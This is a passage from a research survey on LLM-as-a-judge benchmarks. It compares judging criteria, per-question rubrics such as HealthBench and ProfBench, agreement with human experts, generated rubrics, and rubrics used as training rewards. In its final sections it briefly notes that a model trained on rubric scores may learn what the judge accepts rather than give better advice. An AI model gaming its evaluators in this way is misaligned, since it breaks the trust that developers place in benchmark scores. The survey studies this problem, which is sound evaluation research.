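The researchers combined three warning signs into a risk score that doesn't require knowing the correct verdicts: the panel has no clear preference, a judge's confidence doesn't fit the other judges' verdicts, or the verdicts change with the conditions. Accepting verdicts only on the half of LLMBar items with the lowest risk scores reduced the error rate from 37% to 24%. Choosing the half by how much the judges agreed reduced it only to 31%. These figures are rough because each test used only 83 items. Among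 items on which the panel was confident, the risk score was hardly better than chance at finding the mistakes.

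## What criteria does each benchmark give its judge?

Whether a judge favours long answers too much depends on how much it should favour them, and the benchmarks differ on this. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) points out that there are no standards for designing a judge, and each benchmark's designers have written their own instructions.

| Benchmark | Criteria named | Scale | Ties | Reference answer | Baseline model | Aggregation |
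|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, single-answer | Helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, level of detail | 1 to 10 | Not applicable | For mathematics, reasoning and coding | None | Average of 160 grades |
| MT-Bench, pairwise | The same six | First, second or tie | Allowed; a verdict that changes with the order also becomes a tie | As above | None; every pair of models | Average win rate against the other models |
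| AlpacaFarm | Overall preference; one prompt favours long answers and another short ones | First or second | Not allowed | None | Davinci003 | Win rate over 13 judges |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Overall preference | Probability that the answer is better | None; a probability of 50% is half a win | None | GPT-4 Turbo | Average probability, then length control |
| PandaLM | Correctness, conciseness, clarity, comprehensiveness, formality, adherence to instructions | First, second or tie | As in MT-Bench | The judge writes one after its verdict | None; any two models | Wins, losses and ties |
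| Arena-Hard v2.0, hard requests | Mistakes, helpfulness, relevance, conciseness, creativity when needed, missing information | Five verdicts, from significantly better to significantly worse | Half a win | The judge writes its own answer first | o3-mini | Weighted wins in a Bradley-Terry model, with style control |

Wang and colleagues wanted PandaLM's judge to weigh six criteria, but a trained judge takes its standards mainly from its training examples, which in this case were GPT-3.5's verdicts. Zhang and colleagues describe AlpacaEval as using a single general criterion, which leaves the definition of a better answer to the judge.

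### Where the instructions conflict

The criteria conflict most clearly over length. MT-Bench's criteria include "depth" and "level of detail". Arena-Hard's prompt, which Yorke reprints in full, lists conciseness, defined as "not verbose or excessive". PandaLM's criteria include both conciseness and comprehensiveness.

MT-Bench's criteria are also inconsistent. In its pairwise prompt, the judge is instructed to consider level of detail but not to let length influence the verdict, although a more detailed answer is almost always longer. The single-answer prompt, which is used to produce the leaderboard scores, also includes detail as a criterion but omits the warning about length.

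The prompts treat accuracy differently. In MT-Bench's standard prompts, it is one of six factors. When the judge has a reference answer, the criteria are only correctness and helpfulness. That makes sense for mathematics, where creativity rarely matters, but a model's average then combines grades from two rubrics. Arena-Hard's judge must compare both answers with its own and correct any mistakes before it considers anything else.

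MT-Bench and Arena-Hard both use helpfulness as a criterion, but MT-Bench doesn't define it. Arena-Hard defines it as responding correctly or following the instructions, and adds that asking the user to clarify an ambiguous request is better than guessing. An assistant that replies with a question could therefore win a comparison on Arena-Hard but get a low grade on MT-Bench for lack of detail.

Only PandaLM mentions formality, and none of the criteria in the table covers safety. Neither MT-Bench nor Arena-Hard specifies how much weight each criterion gets, so two judges can follow the prompt and still disagree.

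### A short answer against a padded one

Suppose a user asks how long hard-boiled eggs keep. Answer A says in two lines that they keep for about a week in the fridge and should go in within two hours of cooking. Answer B gives the same two facts and adds a useful suggestion to write the date on the box. It also opens with a sentence about how popular eggs are, includes a paragraph on protein and ends with an offer of more help.

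- **MT-Bench, single-answer:** B should get the higher grade, because it has more detail and the prompt doesn't penalise padding.
- **MT-Bench, pairwise:** B still has the advantage on detail, but the judge should ignore its length. The tip about the date is the only good reason to prefer it.
- **AlpacaFarm:** the prompt that favours long answers picks B and the one that favours short answers picks A. The other prompts leave it to the judge.
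- **AlpacaEval 2.0:** the instructions favour neither. If the judge prefers B for its length, length control may later take back some of the credit.
- **PandaLM:** B is more comprehensive, A is more concise and arguably clearer, and both are correct. A tie would be reasonable.
- **Arena-Hard:** A should win, unless the judge considers the tip important information that A lacks.

These predictions are based only on the wording of each judge's instructions, which the judge may not follow. The evidence below suggests that many judges would choose B even when told to value conciseness.

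### Scoring each criterion separately

One way to avoid the conflict is to report a separate score for each criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* suggests this, and lists as a limitation that the study merged accuracy, relevance and creativity into one number.

HELM Instruct, by Zhang and colleagues, has a separate question for each of five criteria and reports a score for each. In the egg example, B would probably score higher for completeness and A for conciseness, and a reader could decide which matters more.

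The scores are also absolute. A win rate shows that one model is better than another, but not whether either is good. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model asked about making a good campfire says only that the wood, the size and the location are all important. This answer could beat a worse one, but a completeness score would show how little information it gives.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on seven sets of requests, with GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and two pools of human workers as graders. Each grader scored five criteria separately, which showed differences that a single overall score would have hidden. GPT-4 had the highest average in 10 of the 20 combinations of grader and criterion. Claude v1.3 did best on understandability and harmlessness, often by a narrow margin. All the graders put many models close to the maximum for understandability, while scores were lowest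 for helpfulness and conciseness.

Across all five criteria, the correlation between pairs of graders ranged from 0.48 to 0.72. The model judges matched people best on harmlessness and completeness, and worst on understandability and conciseness. They gave most answers full marks for understandability, which people did less often, and graded conciseness more harshly than people did. To save money, the model judges were not given the guidelines and graded examples that the human graders had, which may explain some of the disagreement.

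FLASK, which *Style Outweighs Substance* recommends for testing particular skills, divides quality more finely, into 12 skills that include factuality, completeness and conciseness. Its judge scores each answer from 1 to 5 on the skills that matter most for that request.

Prometheus, the trained judge that did badly on JudgeLM's pairs, takes a rubric that describes every score from 1 to 5. For conciseness in the egg example, a 5 might mean "every sentence helps the user store the eggs", and a 3 "correct, but about half the text is unnecessary". These descriptions define the scores more precisely than the word "concise" does alone. In the paper that introduced Prometheus, its scores on 45 rubrics had a Pearson correlation of 0.897 with human scores, about the same as GPT-4's 0.882. Per-question rubrics, such as WildBench's checklists, are even more specific because they describe what matters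 for one request.

### Do judges follow their instructions?

The MT-Bench study has some early evidence that judges often don't follow their instructions. The standard pairwise prompt tells the judge to ignore length and avoid position bias, but GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 nearly always preferred the padded lists. When the researchers removed the warnings and the request for an explanation, the share of GPT-4's verdicts that stayed the same after the answers were swapped fell from 65.0% to 62.5%, or two pairs out of 80. Claude-v1's fell by one pair and GPT-3.5's by six.

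Telling the judge to correct mistakes doesn't guarantee that it will find them either. Yorke ran two models' programs on the three worked examples in a programming problem from Arena-Hard. One program failed all three and the other passed them all, yet GPT-4.1 gave a decisive win to the program that failed. In a later repeat with the same instructions, it reversed its verdict. This is a single case, but it shows that the judge can miss even a serious error.

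*Style Outweighs Substance* tests more systematically which criteria a judge uses. It keeps Arena-Hard's requests but replaces the judge's instructions with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each pair of answers, the judge gives a verdict on every criterion and then an overall verdict. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet).

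| Criterion | Pearson correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The paper concludes that judges put style first and almost ignore conciseness. The result for conciseness is convincing, and it contrasts with HELM Instruct, where model judges were stricter than people about conciseness when asked about it separately. Model judges can apparently recognise padding but give it little weight in their overall verdict.

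The result for style is harder to interpret because a judge that likes an answer for any reason may mark it up on everything, including style. In the paper's analysis of 12,000 GPT-4o judgments, scores for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together, so the correlations can't show which of the three drives the verdict. The judges also seem to apply a different standard of style from the rubric's, which favors a conversational tone and discourages long lists, generic introductions and neat summaries. One small model ranked above GPT-4 with answers that the researchers call verbose, didactic and blandly polite.

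In a second experiment, the researchers introduced the same kind of flaw into every answer from their best-scoring model, a version of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o-mini then judged the altered answers using the five-criterion instructions. Changing the answers themselves is a better way to find out what affects its judgments.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
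| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Everything compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

Compressing the answers lowered the model's score almost five times as much as adding factual errors did, even though the judge's instructions list conciseness as a criterion and say that short answers usually score higher on it. But the changes differed in size, since the factual error affected one statement in a long answer while the sarcasm ran through the whole text. Compression also removed useful tips and code comments, so some of the drop was deserved. And GPT-4o-mini may have failed to detect the errors, in which case the result would reflect poor fact-checking rather than a preference for style over truth.

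Both experiments used the researchers' rubric, not Arena-Hard's. Arena-Hard's instructions don't mention style or safety, and they require the judge to write its own answer first, which the researchers' instructions forbid. This last difference may not matter much, since removing the step from Arena-Hard's instructions hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's judgments. Changing the criteria or the baseline model had a much larger effect.

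### How much of the verdict do the criteria explain?

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, used the same five criteria to ask whether a judge's overall verdict follows from its verdicts on each one. They converted every verdict to a number from 1 to 5 and fitted a linear regression:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, the f terms are the scores for the five criteria, each β is the weight of a criterion, and ε is what remains. The measure of fit is

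R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²

where ô is the regression's prediction and ō is the average verdict. An R² of 1 means that the criterion scores fully determine the verdict, and 0 means that they say nothing about it. Feuer and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula with squares and products of the scores, which raised R² by only two to four percentage points. The table uses the better of the two fits.

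| Judge | Variation in verdicts that the criteria leave unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Even GPT-4o-mini's criterion scores fail to explain about a quarter of the variation in its overall verdicts. When DeepSeek-R1-32B judges without reasoning, its criterion scores barely predict its verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained variation as a measure of a judge's hidden bias.

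That may be too harsh, because the judge's instructions are to decide how much each criterion matters for the task. A judge could go entirely by correctness on half of the requests and entirely by style on the other half. If the two scores are independent and have equal variance, the best single set of weights is 0.5 for each criterion, and R² is only 0.5, even though every verdict follows from the rubric.

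But this defence fails if the criteria are strongly correlated. If correctness and style had a correlation of 0.93, the same judge would have an R² of about 0.97, since it would hardly matter which criterion the judge used. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. These are averages over four judges, so they don't show how strongly the criteria are correlated for any one judge, but they make changing weights a less likely explanation for the largest gaps.

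Technical failures are another possible cause. When the software could not find a score in a judge's output, it recorded no preference. This happened for about 13% and 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's criterion scores in the first two sets of comparisons, but for less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's.

Feuer and colleagues take the high correlations between criteria as a sign that judges can't tell the criteria apart. But some correlation would appear even with a perfect judge, because the models compared ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 that would do badly on almost any criterion. Judges again separated only conciseness from the other criteria, then largely ignored it in the overall verdict.

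Separate scores for each criterion can also mislead a developer who wants to know what to fix. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, had different judges score three systems on the same criteria. All three systems scored lowest on making false statements when GPT-5.5 was the judge, and lowest on giving in to pressure from the user when Grok 4.3 was. The systems' apparent weaknesses therefore depended more on the judge than on the system. When GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both flagged a conversation, they largely agreed on which criteria it violated, so they disagreed mainly about which conversations to flag.

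### Does this undermine the rankings?

Feuer and colleagues argue that benchmarks like Arena-Hard can produce high-confidence rankings that are largely noise. They cite a regression that explains at least 99.8% of the variation in final leaderboard scores but at most 74% of the variation in individual verdicts. They believe that converting verdicts to a ranking hides the judge's uncertainty.

Random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of verdicts. Arena-Hard's ranking had a Spearman correlation of 93.2% with human votes, which a ranking made mostly of noise couldn't match, though that result came from a stronger judge with Arena-Hard's own instructions. A consistent preference for the wrong things would be more serious, because combining verdicts would preserve it.

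*Style Outweighs Substance* looks for this by comparing Arena-Hard with SOS-Bench, a collection of 19 existing tests with known answers. SOS-Bench covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety, used as stand-ins for honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness. The table shows what happened to one version of Llama 3 8B after further training on preferences with DPO.

| Measure | Before DPO | After DPO |
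|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 18.0 | 40.8 |
| World knowledge | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Instruction following | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| Safety | 43.9 | 48.9 |

The Arena-Hard score more than doubled, while the model became somewhat safer and slightly less knowledgeable. As in the MT-Bench and PandaLM experiments, training improved the judge's evaluations of the answers far more than the model's knowledge.

SOS-Bench is a weak test of helpfulness, though. Only 740 of its 152,380 questions test instruction following, and the 1.9-point gain on those questions is smaller than the margin of error. A model that knows the facts can also still mislead, so factual knowledge doesn't establish honesty.

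Li and colleagues designed Arena-Hard to distinguish between models and agree with people, and neither goal requires the judge to weigh its criteria in any particular way. Figures in *Style Outweighs Substance* partly support this defence. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard's correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.81, while its correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, were 0.51 and 0.40. But Chatbot Arena's correlations with those collections were only 0.65 and 0.68, so human voters' rankings also differ from the test rankings. The MT-Bench researchers had already recommended using preference benchmarks alongside tests of ability.

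Style control, now part of Arena-Hard's official scoring, addresses part of the criticism. It would help when an answer wins by being long, but it has no term for tone, and changing the tone lowered scores the most in the experiment with altered answers.

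## How do rubrics written for each question work?

The criteria in MT-Bench or Arena-Hard apply to every request, so they have to be general, and the judge must decide each time what "accuracy" or "helpfulness" requires. Whoever writes a per-question rubric makes that decision in advance, in a list of statements for the judge to mark true or false. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*. A general criterion might require all relevant clinical facts, which a judge can check only if it knows them all, while a specific one might require advice on the dose of paracetamol for a user who weighs 50 kg.

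WildBench has a checklist for each question, but its judge still gives one overall grade. In all but one of the benchmarks below, the judge only checks the response against each criterion, and a program adds up the points.

Grading against a list of criteria can reveal omissions that a judge would otherwise miss in a fluent answer. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test of Chinese legal practice, shows one answer graded twice. The question was about a couple who divorced on paper, went on living together and then disputed lottery winnings. Without a rubric, the judge gave the answer 76.5 points out of 80. With one, it gave 49, because the answer never mentioned why the couple had divorced, considered only one of two grounds for challenging a receipt, and left out an article of the Civil Code. The researchers chose this example to support their argument, but it is consistent with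 the results from MultiChallenge, whose judge became far more reliable once each conversation had its own yes-or-no question.

### HealthBench and its points

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, applies the method to medicine. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the benchmark. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and physicians wrote the rubrics. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should not do.

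Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, calculate an answer's score on these rubrics as

score = Σ wₖvₖ / Σ max(wₖ, 0)

where wₖ is the number of points for criterion k, and vₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The denominator counts only the positive points, so an answer gets 100% if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one.

Suppose a parent writes that their six-week-old baby has a temperature of 38.5°C. An assistant explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection and tells the parent to see a doctor today, but suggests giving a dose of paracetamol first. The reply might score as follows on an invented rubric for this request.

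| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help today | 10 | Yes |
| Explains that fever at this age can mean a serious infection | 5 | Yes |
| Asks about feeding, breathing or drowsiness | 5 | No |
| Suggests trying medicine before seeing a doctor | −8 | Yes |

The score is (10 + 5 − 8) / 20, or 35%. Without the negative criterion, it would be 75%. An answer that only suggested the medicine would get −40%. Negative scores occur in practice. The weakest model averaged just below zero on the hardest consultation questions in LexRubric, a legal benchmark with the same range of points.

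Adding up points also lets good advice make up for bad advice. If a rubric had 100 positive points, an answer with a dangerous error worth −10 could still score 90%. A high average can therefore hide serious failures. The survey describes a similar problem in HealthBench's results. Leading models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing information.

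### How far physicians agree

HealthBench's usual judge is GPT-4.1, which decides whether an answer meets a given criterion. To test it, OpenAI collected 60,896 physician verdicts on 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), an analysis of these verdicts, cites a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that always answered "met" would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts but have a macro F1 of 0.44. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician.

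The test covers only 34 "consensus" criteria, each of which applies to many conversations. It is therefore weaker evidence about the criteria physicians wrote for a single conversation, and those criteria are the main reason to use per-question rubrics.

Physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of the cases. Nearly all the cases had exactly two physicians, so any verdict on a disputed case contradicts one of them, and even an ideal judge could match only about 89% of the individual verdicts. Some of the physicians' agreement would also be expected by chance. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two physicians who marked criteria as met at that rate without reading the answers would still agree about 65% of the time. Corrected for chance, the physicians' 77.5% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.36.

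A few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain this. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most erratic reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points. Differences between criteria account for another 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as inconsistency in how physicians judge particular cases, which overstates the inconsistency. Their statistical model has no term for the answer being graded, so the 81.8% must also include real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't.

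Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, barely more than when nothing was. A benchmark designer could therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing details, but only slightly, because missing information explains only about 3% of the variation. Adding those details would also make the conversations less realistic, since real users often leave them out.

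Another reason to doubt HealthBench's rubrics is that physicians' own answers can score poorly on them. Skalnes and colleagues compared the physician-written answers in HealthBench with deliberately poor ones from a small model, which they had told to satisfy the rubric for a different question. The physician's answer met a larger share of the expert criteria only about 60% of the time, counting ties as losses. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that the physicians' answers scored poorly. This may be because physicians write briefly, while a long list of criteria rewards answers that cover everything. If so, the rubrics may describe an ideal answer that few physicians would give.

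### Beyond medicine

BiGGen Bench, which uses per-question rubrics for general requests, is the exception to counting points. *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, 2025) describes 77 tasks that test nine abilities, including reasoning, safety and tool use. Each of its 765 requests comes with a reference answer and a rubric like those of Prometheus, with a description of every score from 1 to 5. The judge still has to choose a grade, but the descriptions are specific to the request. For a mathematics problem, they might cover whether the explanation substitutes the variables logically.

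BiGGen Bench provides some of the most direct evidence that specific rubrics help. It had judge models grade the same answers using three kinds of criteria, then compared their scores with human scores. Judges agreed with people more when they used per-question rubrics than when they used MT-Bench's general criteria, and an open judge with specific rubrics did better than GPT-4 Turbo with general ones. FLASK's skill-based criteria did worse than the general ones, so more detail doesn't help unless it suits the request. Even with per-question rubrics, GPT-4 Turbo's average Pearson correlation with human scores was only 0.62, ranging from 0.72 for working with given material to 0.48 for understanding what other people think and feel.

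*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tests professional work in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. It recruited 38 specialists to write 80 tasks, such as writing a detailed investment memo on how a vaccine fund raises money. Each task has roughly 15 to 60 criteria, weighted from 1 (optional) to 4 (critical). GPT-5, the best model when the benchmark launched, scored 65.9%.

Since ProfBench has no negative weights, a model might raise its score just by writing more. Wang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5's verbosity setting. Answers that were 31% shorter than usual scored 3.0 points lower, and answers that were 32% longer scored 1.1 points higher. These effects are small compared with the swings that one sentence in the prompt could cause on AlpacaEval.

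A detailed rubric doesn't remove a judge's bias towards particular models, though. ProfBench compared each judge's pass rates with those of human experts. GPT-4.1-nano's pass rate was 14.5 points below the experts' for answers from o3, but only 0.7 points below for answers from Grok 4. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, its difference from the experts varied by at most one point between models.

ResearchRubrics applies human-written criteria to the reports of deep-research agents, which search for information and write up what they find. Its requests and rubrics are also one of the sources for RuverBench, a judge test set described below.

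### How reliably judges check one criterion

Three studies from 2026 compare judges with people on individual criteria.

In *LexRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B as a judge of answers to Chinese legal questions. Each of the benchmark's 12,337 criteria covers one requirement, so citing a law and applying it to the facts are separate checks. Three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 questions. On average, the judge gave the same verdict as an expert 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.589. Its ranking of the models agreed with the experts' on 90% of pairs.

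Replacing the judge with GPT-5 or another large model hardly changed the ranking of the benchmark's 18 models, with Spearman correlations above 0.99. However, the full list is easy to rank because scores range from 6% to 75%, and the top three models were too close to separate.

*FinResearchBench II* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 checks of financial reports. A judge and an analyst agreed 84.8% of the time on average (kappa 0.694), while two analysts agreed 81.1% of the time (kappa 0.622). As with MT-Bench, the higher figure doesn't mean the judges grade better than the analysts.

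*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuverBench, which has 2,458 checks with human labels, 1,615 on research reports and 843 on the work of coding agents. The judge reads everything a coding agent did, which averages 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for a research report. The study measures balanced accuracy, which averages how often the judge passes answers that meet a criterion and how often it fails answers that don't. Guessing gives 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding with 89.4%. The human graders scored 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, so the best judges were about as accurate as people.

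The judges made two main kinds of mistakes. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, or they added requirements that the criterion didn't include. In one case, the criterion prohibited the assistant from revealing its hidden instructions. The assistant refused to share a secret key but explained that a hidden rule forbade it. The judge passed the answer because the key had stayed secret. The best judges also made different mistakes from one another. On coding, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only about a fifth on average, so combining their verdicts might help.

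The table brings these results together with those from HealthBench and ProfBench.

| Benchmark | Judge and people | People and one another | What the checks cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Macro F1 0.709 | Macro F1 0.57–0.73 | 34 shared criteria |
| ProfBench | Macro F1 0.792 (best judge) | Kappa 0.912 | Expert criteria for long reports |
| LexRubric | 79.4%, kappa 0.589 | Not reported | Expert criteria for 50 questions |
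| FinResearchBench II | 84.8%, kappa 0.694 | 81.1%, kappa 0.622 | Criteria that models wrote |
| RuverBench | Balanced accuracy 94.7% and 89.4% (best judges) | 90.4%, kappa 0.808 | Human-written criteria, without the ambiguous ones |

The benchmarks use different measures, and kappa also depends on how often answers pass, so these results don't show that judges are better at finance than at law. The LexRubric judge's 79.4% agreement is close to the 77.5% between HealthBench's physicians, but its kappa of 0.589 is much higher than their 0.36. Most of that difference comes from HealthBench's high pass rate. If 77% of LexRubric's criteria were met, as in HealthBench, the same agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.42.

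The human labels differ too. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, and settled disagreements between graders before testing any judge. The LexRubric and FinResearchBench II figures compare judges with individual experts, so the experts' mistakes count against the judge. Readers can assess whether a judge is good enough for a particular benchmark by looking at how well people agree on the same checks, but LexRubric doesn't report this.

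### The cost of expert rubrics

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of money and expert time. Three legal experts worked on each LexRubric question, and each earned between $44 and $74 for it. The total was about $154,000 for 872 questions. The final benchmark includes 649 of them, so the cost per included question was about $237. ProfBench's specialists spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41.4% of their criteria.

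Luan and colleagues avoided this cost by having models write all the criteria for FinResearchBench II. They collected reports from ten products on 104 financial questions, and models wrote 14,450 candidate criteria based on those reports. Two filters then reduced the number:

1. Three judges had to agree on whether each of the ten reports met the criterion, which left 3,687.
2. At least one report had to pass and at least one had to fail, which left 2,600. Nearly all the criteria removed at this step were ones that every report met.

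The first filter removes unclear criteria, but judges can agree on a criterion that doesn't matter. The second makes the products easier to tell apart, but it also keeps the benchmark from detecting a failing that all ten share. If every report ignored an important risk, all ten would fail a criterion about that risk, and the filter would remove that criterion.

*Rubricon* describes a method that looks for such gaps. It needs example answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and it assumes that the stronger model's answers are usually better. For each criterion c, it calculates

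e(c) = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

If 80% of the stronger model's answers and 50% of the weaker model's meet a criterion, e(c) is 0.30. A negative value suggests that the criterion rewards the wrong thing. The method then has three stages:

1. A model writes five draft rubrics, and the software keeps the one with the highest average e(c).
2. The model adds criteria from the other drafts and for any part of the request that the rubric doesn't cover. It also writes a deliberately bad answer that the rubric might miss, and another that meets every criterion. A separate reviewer looks for faults in both, and the model turns these into new criteria.
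3. The software removes criteria with e(c) below −0.10 and those that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

Tkachenko and colleagues ran the last two stages twice, then used the finished rubrics to rank answers from eight models. The average Spearman correlation with rankings from expert rubrics was 0.428 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. On HealthBench the correlation was 0.388, so an answer's ranks under the two rubrics typically differ by about two and a half places out of eight, compared with just over three if the order were random. The test is hard because all eight models are fairly strong, but the results show that the generated rubrics are still a poor substitute for expert ones when ranking answers to a single question.

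### Testing a generated rubric by editing answers

Two rubrics can give similar scores to a set of answers even though they ask for different things, simply because good answers tend to do well on both. Interventional transfer, the method that Skalnes and colleagues propose, is to change an answer so that it satisfies one rubric and see what happens to its score on the other. A model edits the answer as little as possible so that it meets every generated criterion. The measure of success is

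Q = (expert criteria met after − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before

If an answer originally fails ten expert criteria and the edited version fails nine, Q is 10%. The researchers also do the reverse, editing the answer to fail every generated criterion and counting the expert criteria that it met before but now fails.

One experiment changed GPT-5.6 Terra's answers to 105 HealthBench questions so that they scored worse or better on rubrics generated by three models. Answers that were made to score worse also failed 55% to 70% of the expert criteria they had met before. Making answers score better hardly helped on the expert criteria, and only Claude Opus 5's rubrics led to a clear gain, of 11%. All three sets of rubrics had scored as mediocre on more familiar measures, such as similarity of wording or correlation between scores, which did not reveal the difference.

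The likely reason is that a strong model's answers already cover the obvious points, which both rubrics include, and the model-written and physician-written rubrics differ on the less obvious ones. When the researchers revised answers to meet one failed criterion at a time, 82% to 87% of the generated criteria had no effect on the expert score.

The good result for detecting worse answers is less impressive than it looks, because an answer that fails every criterion on a sensible rubric would probably score badly on any other rubric too. But the single-criterion edits showed the same pattern, with smaller changes. A generated rubric therefore seems useful to developers for detecting when a new version has got worse, but a poor guide to making a good assistant better.

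### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers now use rubrics to train assistants as well as to test them. In training, an answer's rubric score replaces a reward model's score.

Tkachenko and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with rubrics from their method, then tested it with the physicians' rubrics on 500 other prompts. Training raised its score by 20.5%, to 4.5% above the score of a model trained with rubrics from the best rival method. The lead over the rival remained when two other judges graded the same answers.

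This seems to contradict the finding that satisfying generated rubrics does little for expert scores. But Qwen3.5-9B is a small model and probably still missed many of the obvious points that both kinds of rubric include, while GPT-5.6 Terra had less to gain from them. If this explains the difference, generated rubrics should become less useful as rewards as the model in training improves. The two studies also generated their rubrics differently, which may account for part of the difference.

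Training a model on rubrics makes those rubrics less useful for testing it. Skalnes and colleagues cite one project that trained a model directly on HealthBench's expert criteria, and another that condensed them into 29 general criteria to use as a reward. A high HealthBench score for such a model shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the model gives better medical advice. As with AlpacaFarm's reward models, the model may have learned what the judge accepts. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that switching to a stronger judge won't always reveal this.

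Testing on prompts left out of training, as the *Rubricon* study did, keeps a model from learning the answers to the test questions. The model can still learn habits that physicians' rubrics tend to reward, such as always recommending a follow-up appointment. Some criteria also recur across HealthBench conversations, so a new conversation may not have new criteria. The ProfBench researchers keep half of their tasks private, which prevents direct training on those tasks, but a model can still be trained on the public half, which has the same style of rubric. A stricter check would use new questions and rubrics from experts who didn't work on the originals.

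## Does standardising a rubric make verdicts consistent and correct?

A rubric can make judges consistent without making them accurate. If a rubric gave one point for every 100 words, any judge that could count would give an answer the same score every time, but the score would be a poor measure of the answer's quality. Consistency is also easier to measure because it only requires running the judge again, whereas measuring accuracy requires trustworthy human verdicts.

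Benchmark designers could standardise four things. So far they share only parts of each.

| What could be standardised | What benchmarks tend to share | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Some form of accuracy and helpfulness | The definitions, and the rest of the list |
| Scale and points | Yes-or-no criteria with points, in most tests with per-question rubrics | The points, which run from −10 to 10 in HealthBench and from 1 to 4 in ProfBench |
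| Judging procedure | Some protection against position bias when comparing pairs | The judge model, its version and prompt, and whether it checks one criterion per call or many |
| Reporting | One overall score or win rate | The measure of agreement with people, and the treatment of ties |

### Clarifying the wording

If several judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be ambiguous. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether a model could fix such wording without seeing any human verdicts. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, split each rubric into small clauses. Five judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google applied the clauses to a fifth of the data, and the editor rewrote the clauses they disagreed on most, adding examples where it could. The judges then graded the rest of the data with both the original and the rewritten rubrics.

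The data came from three sets that people had already graded: news summaries (SummEval), the physicians' verdicts from HealthBench, and short conversations (USR). Han and Kim measured agreement among the judges with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. The last column of the table uses a different measure for each dataset, so its rows aren't comparable with one another.

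| Dataset | Change in agreement among judges (α) | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.005 |

Only the 0.069 gain in alpha on SummEval met the standard that Han and Kim had set in advance. The judges' disagreement there fell from 42% of the chance level to 35%. Alpha hardly changed when the editor rewrote the same number of other clauses, picked at random, so the gain depended on choosing the contested clauses. But the judges' grades came no closer to those of the experts who had graded the summaries.

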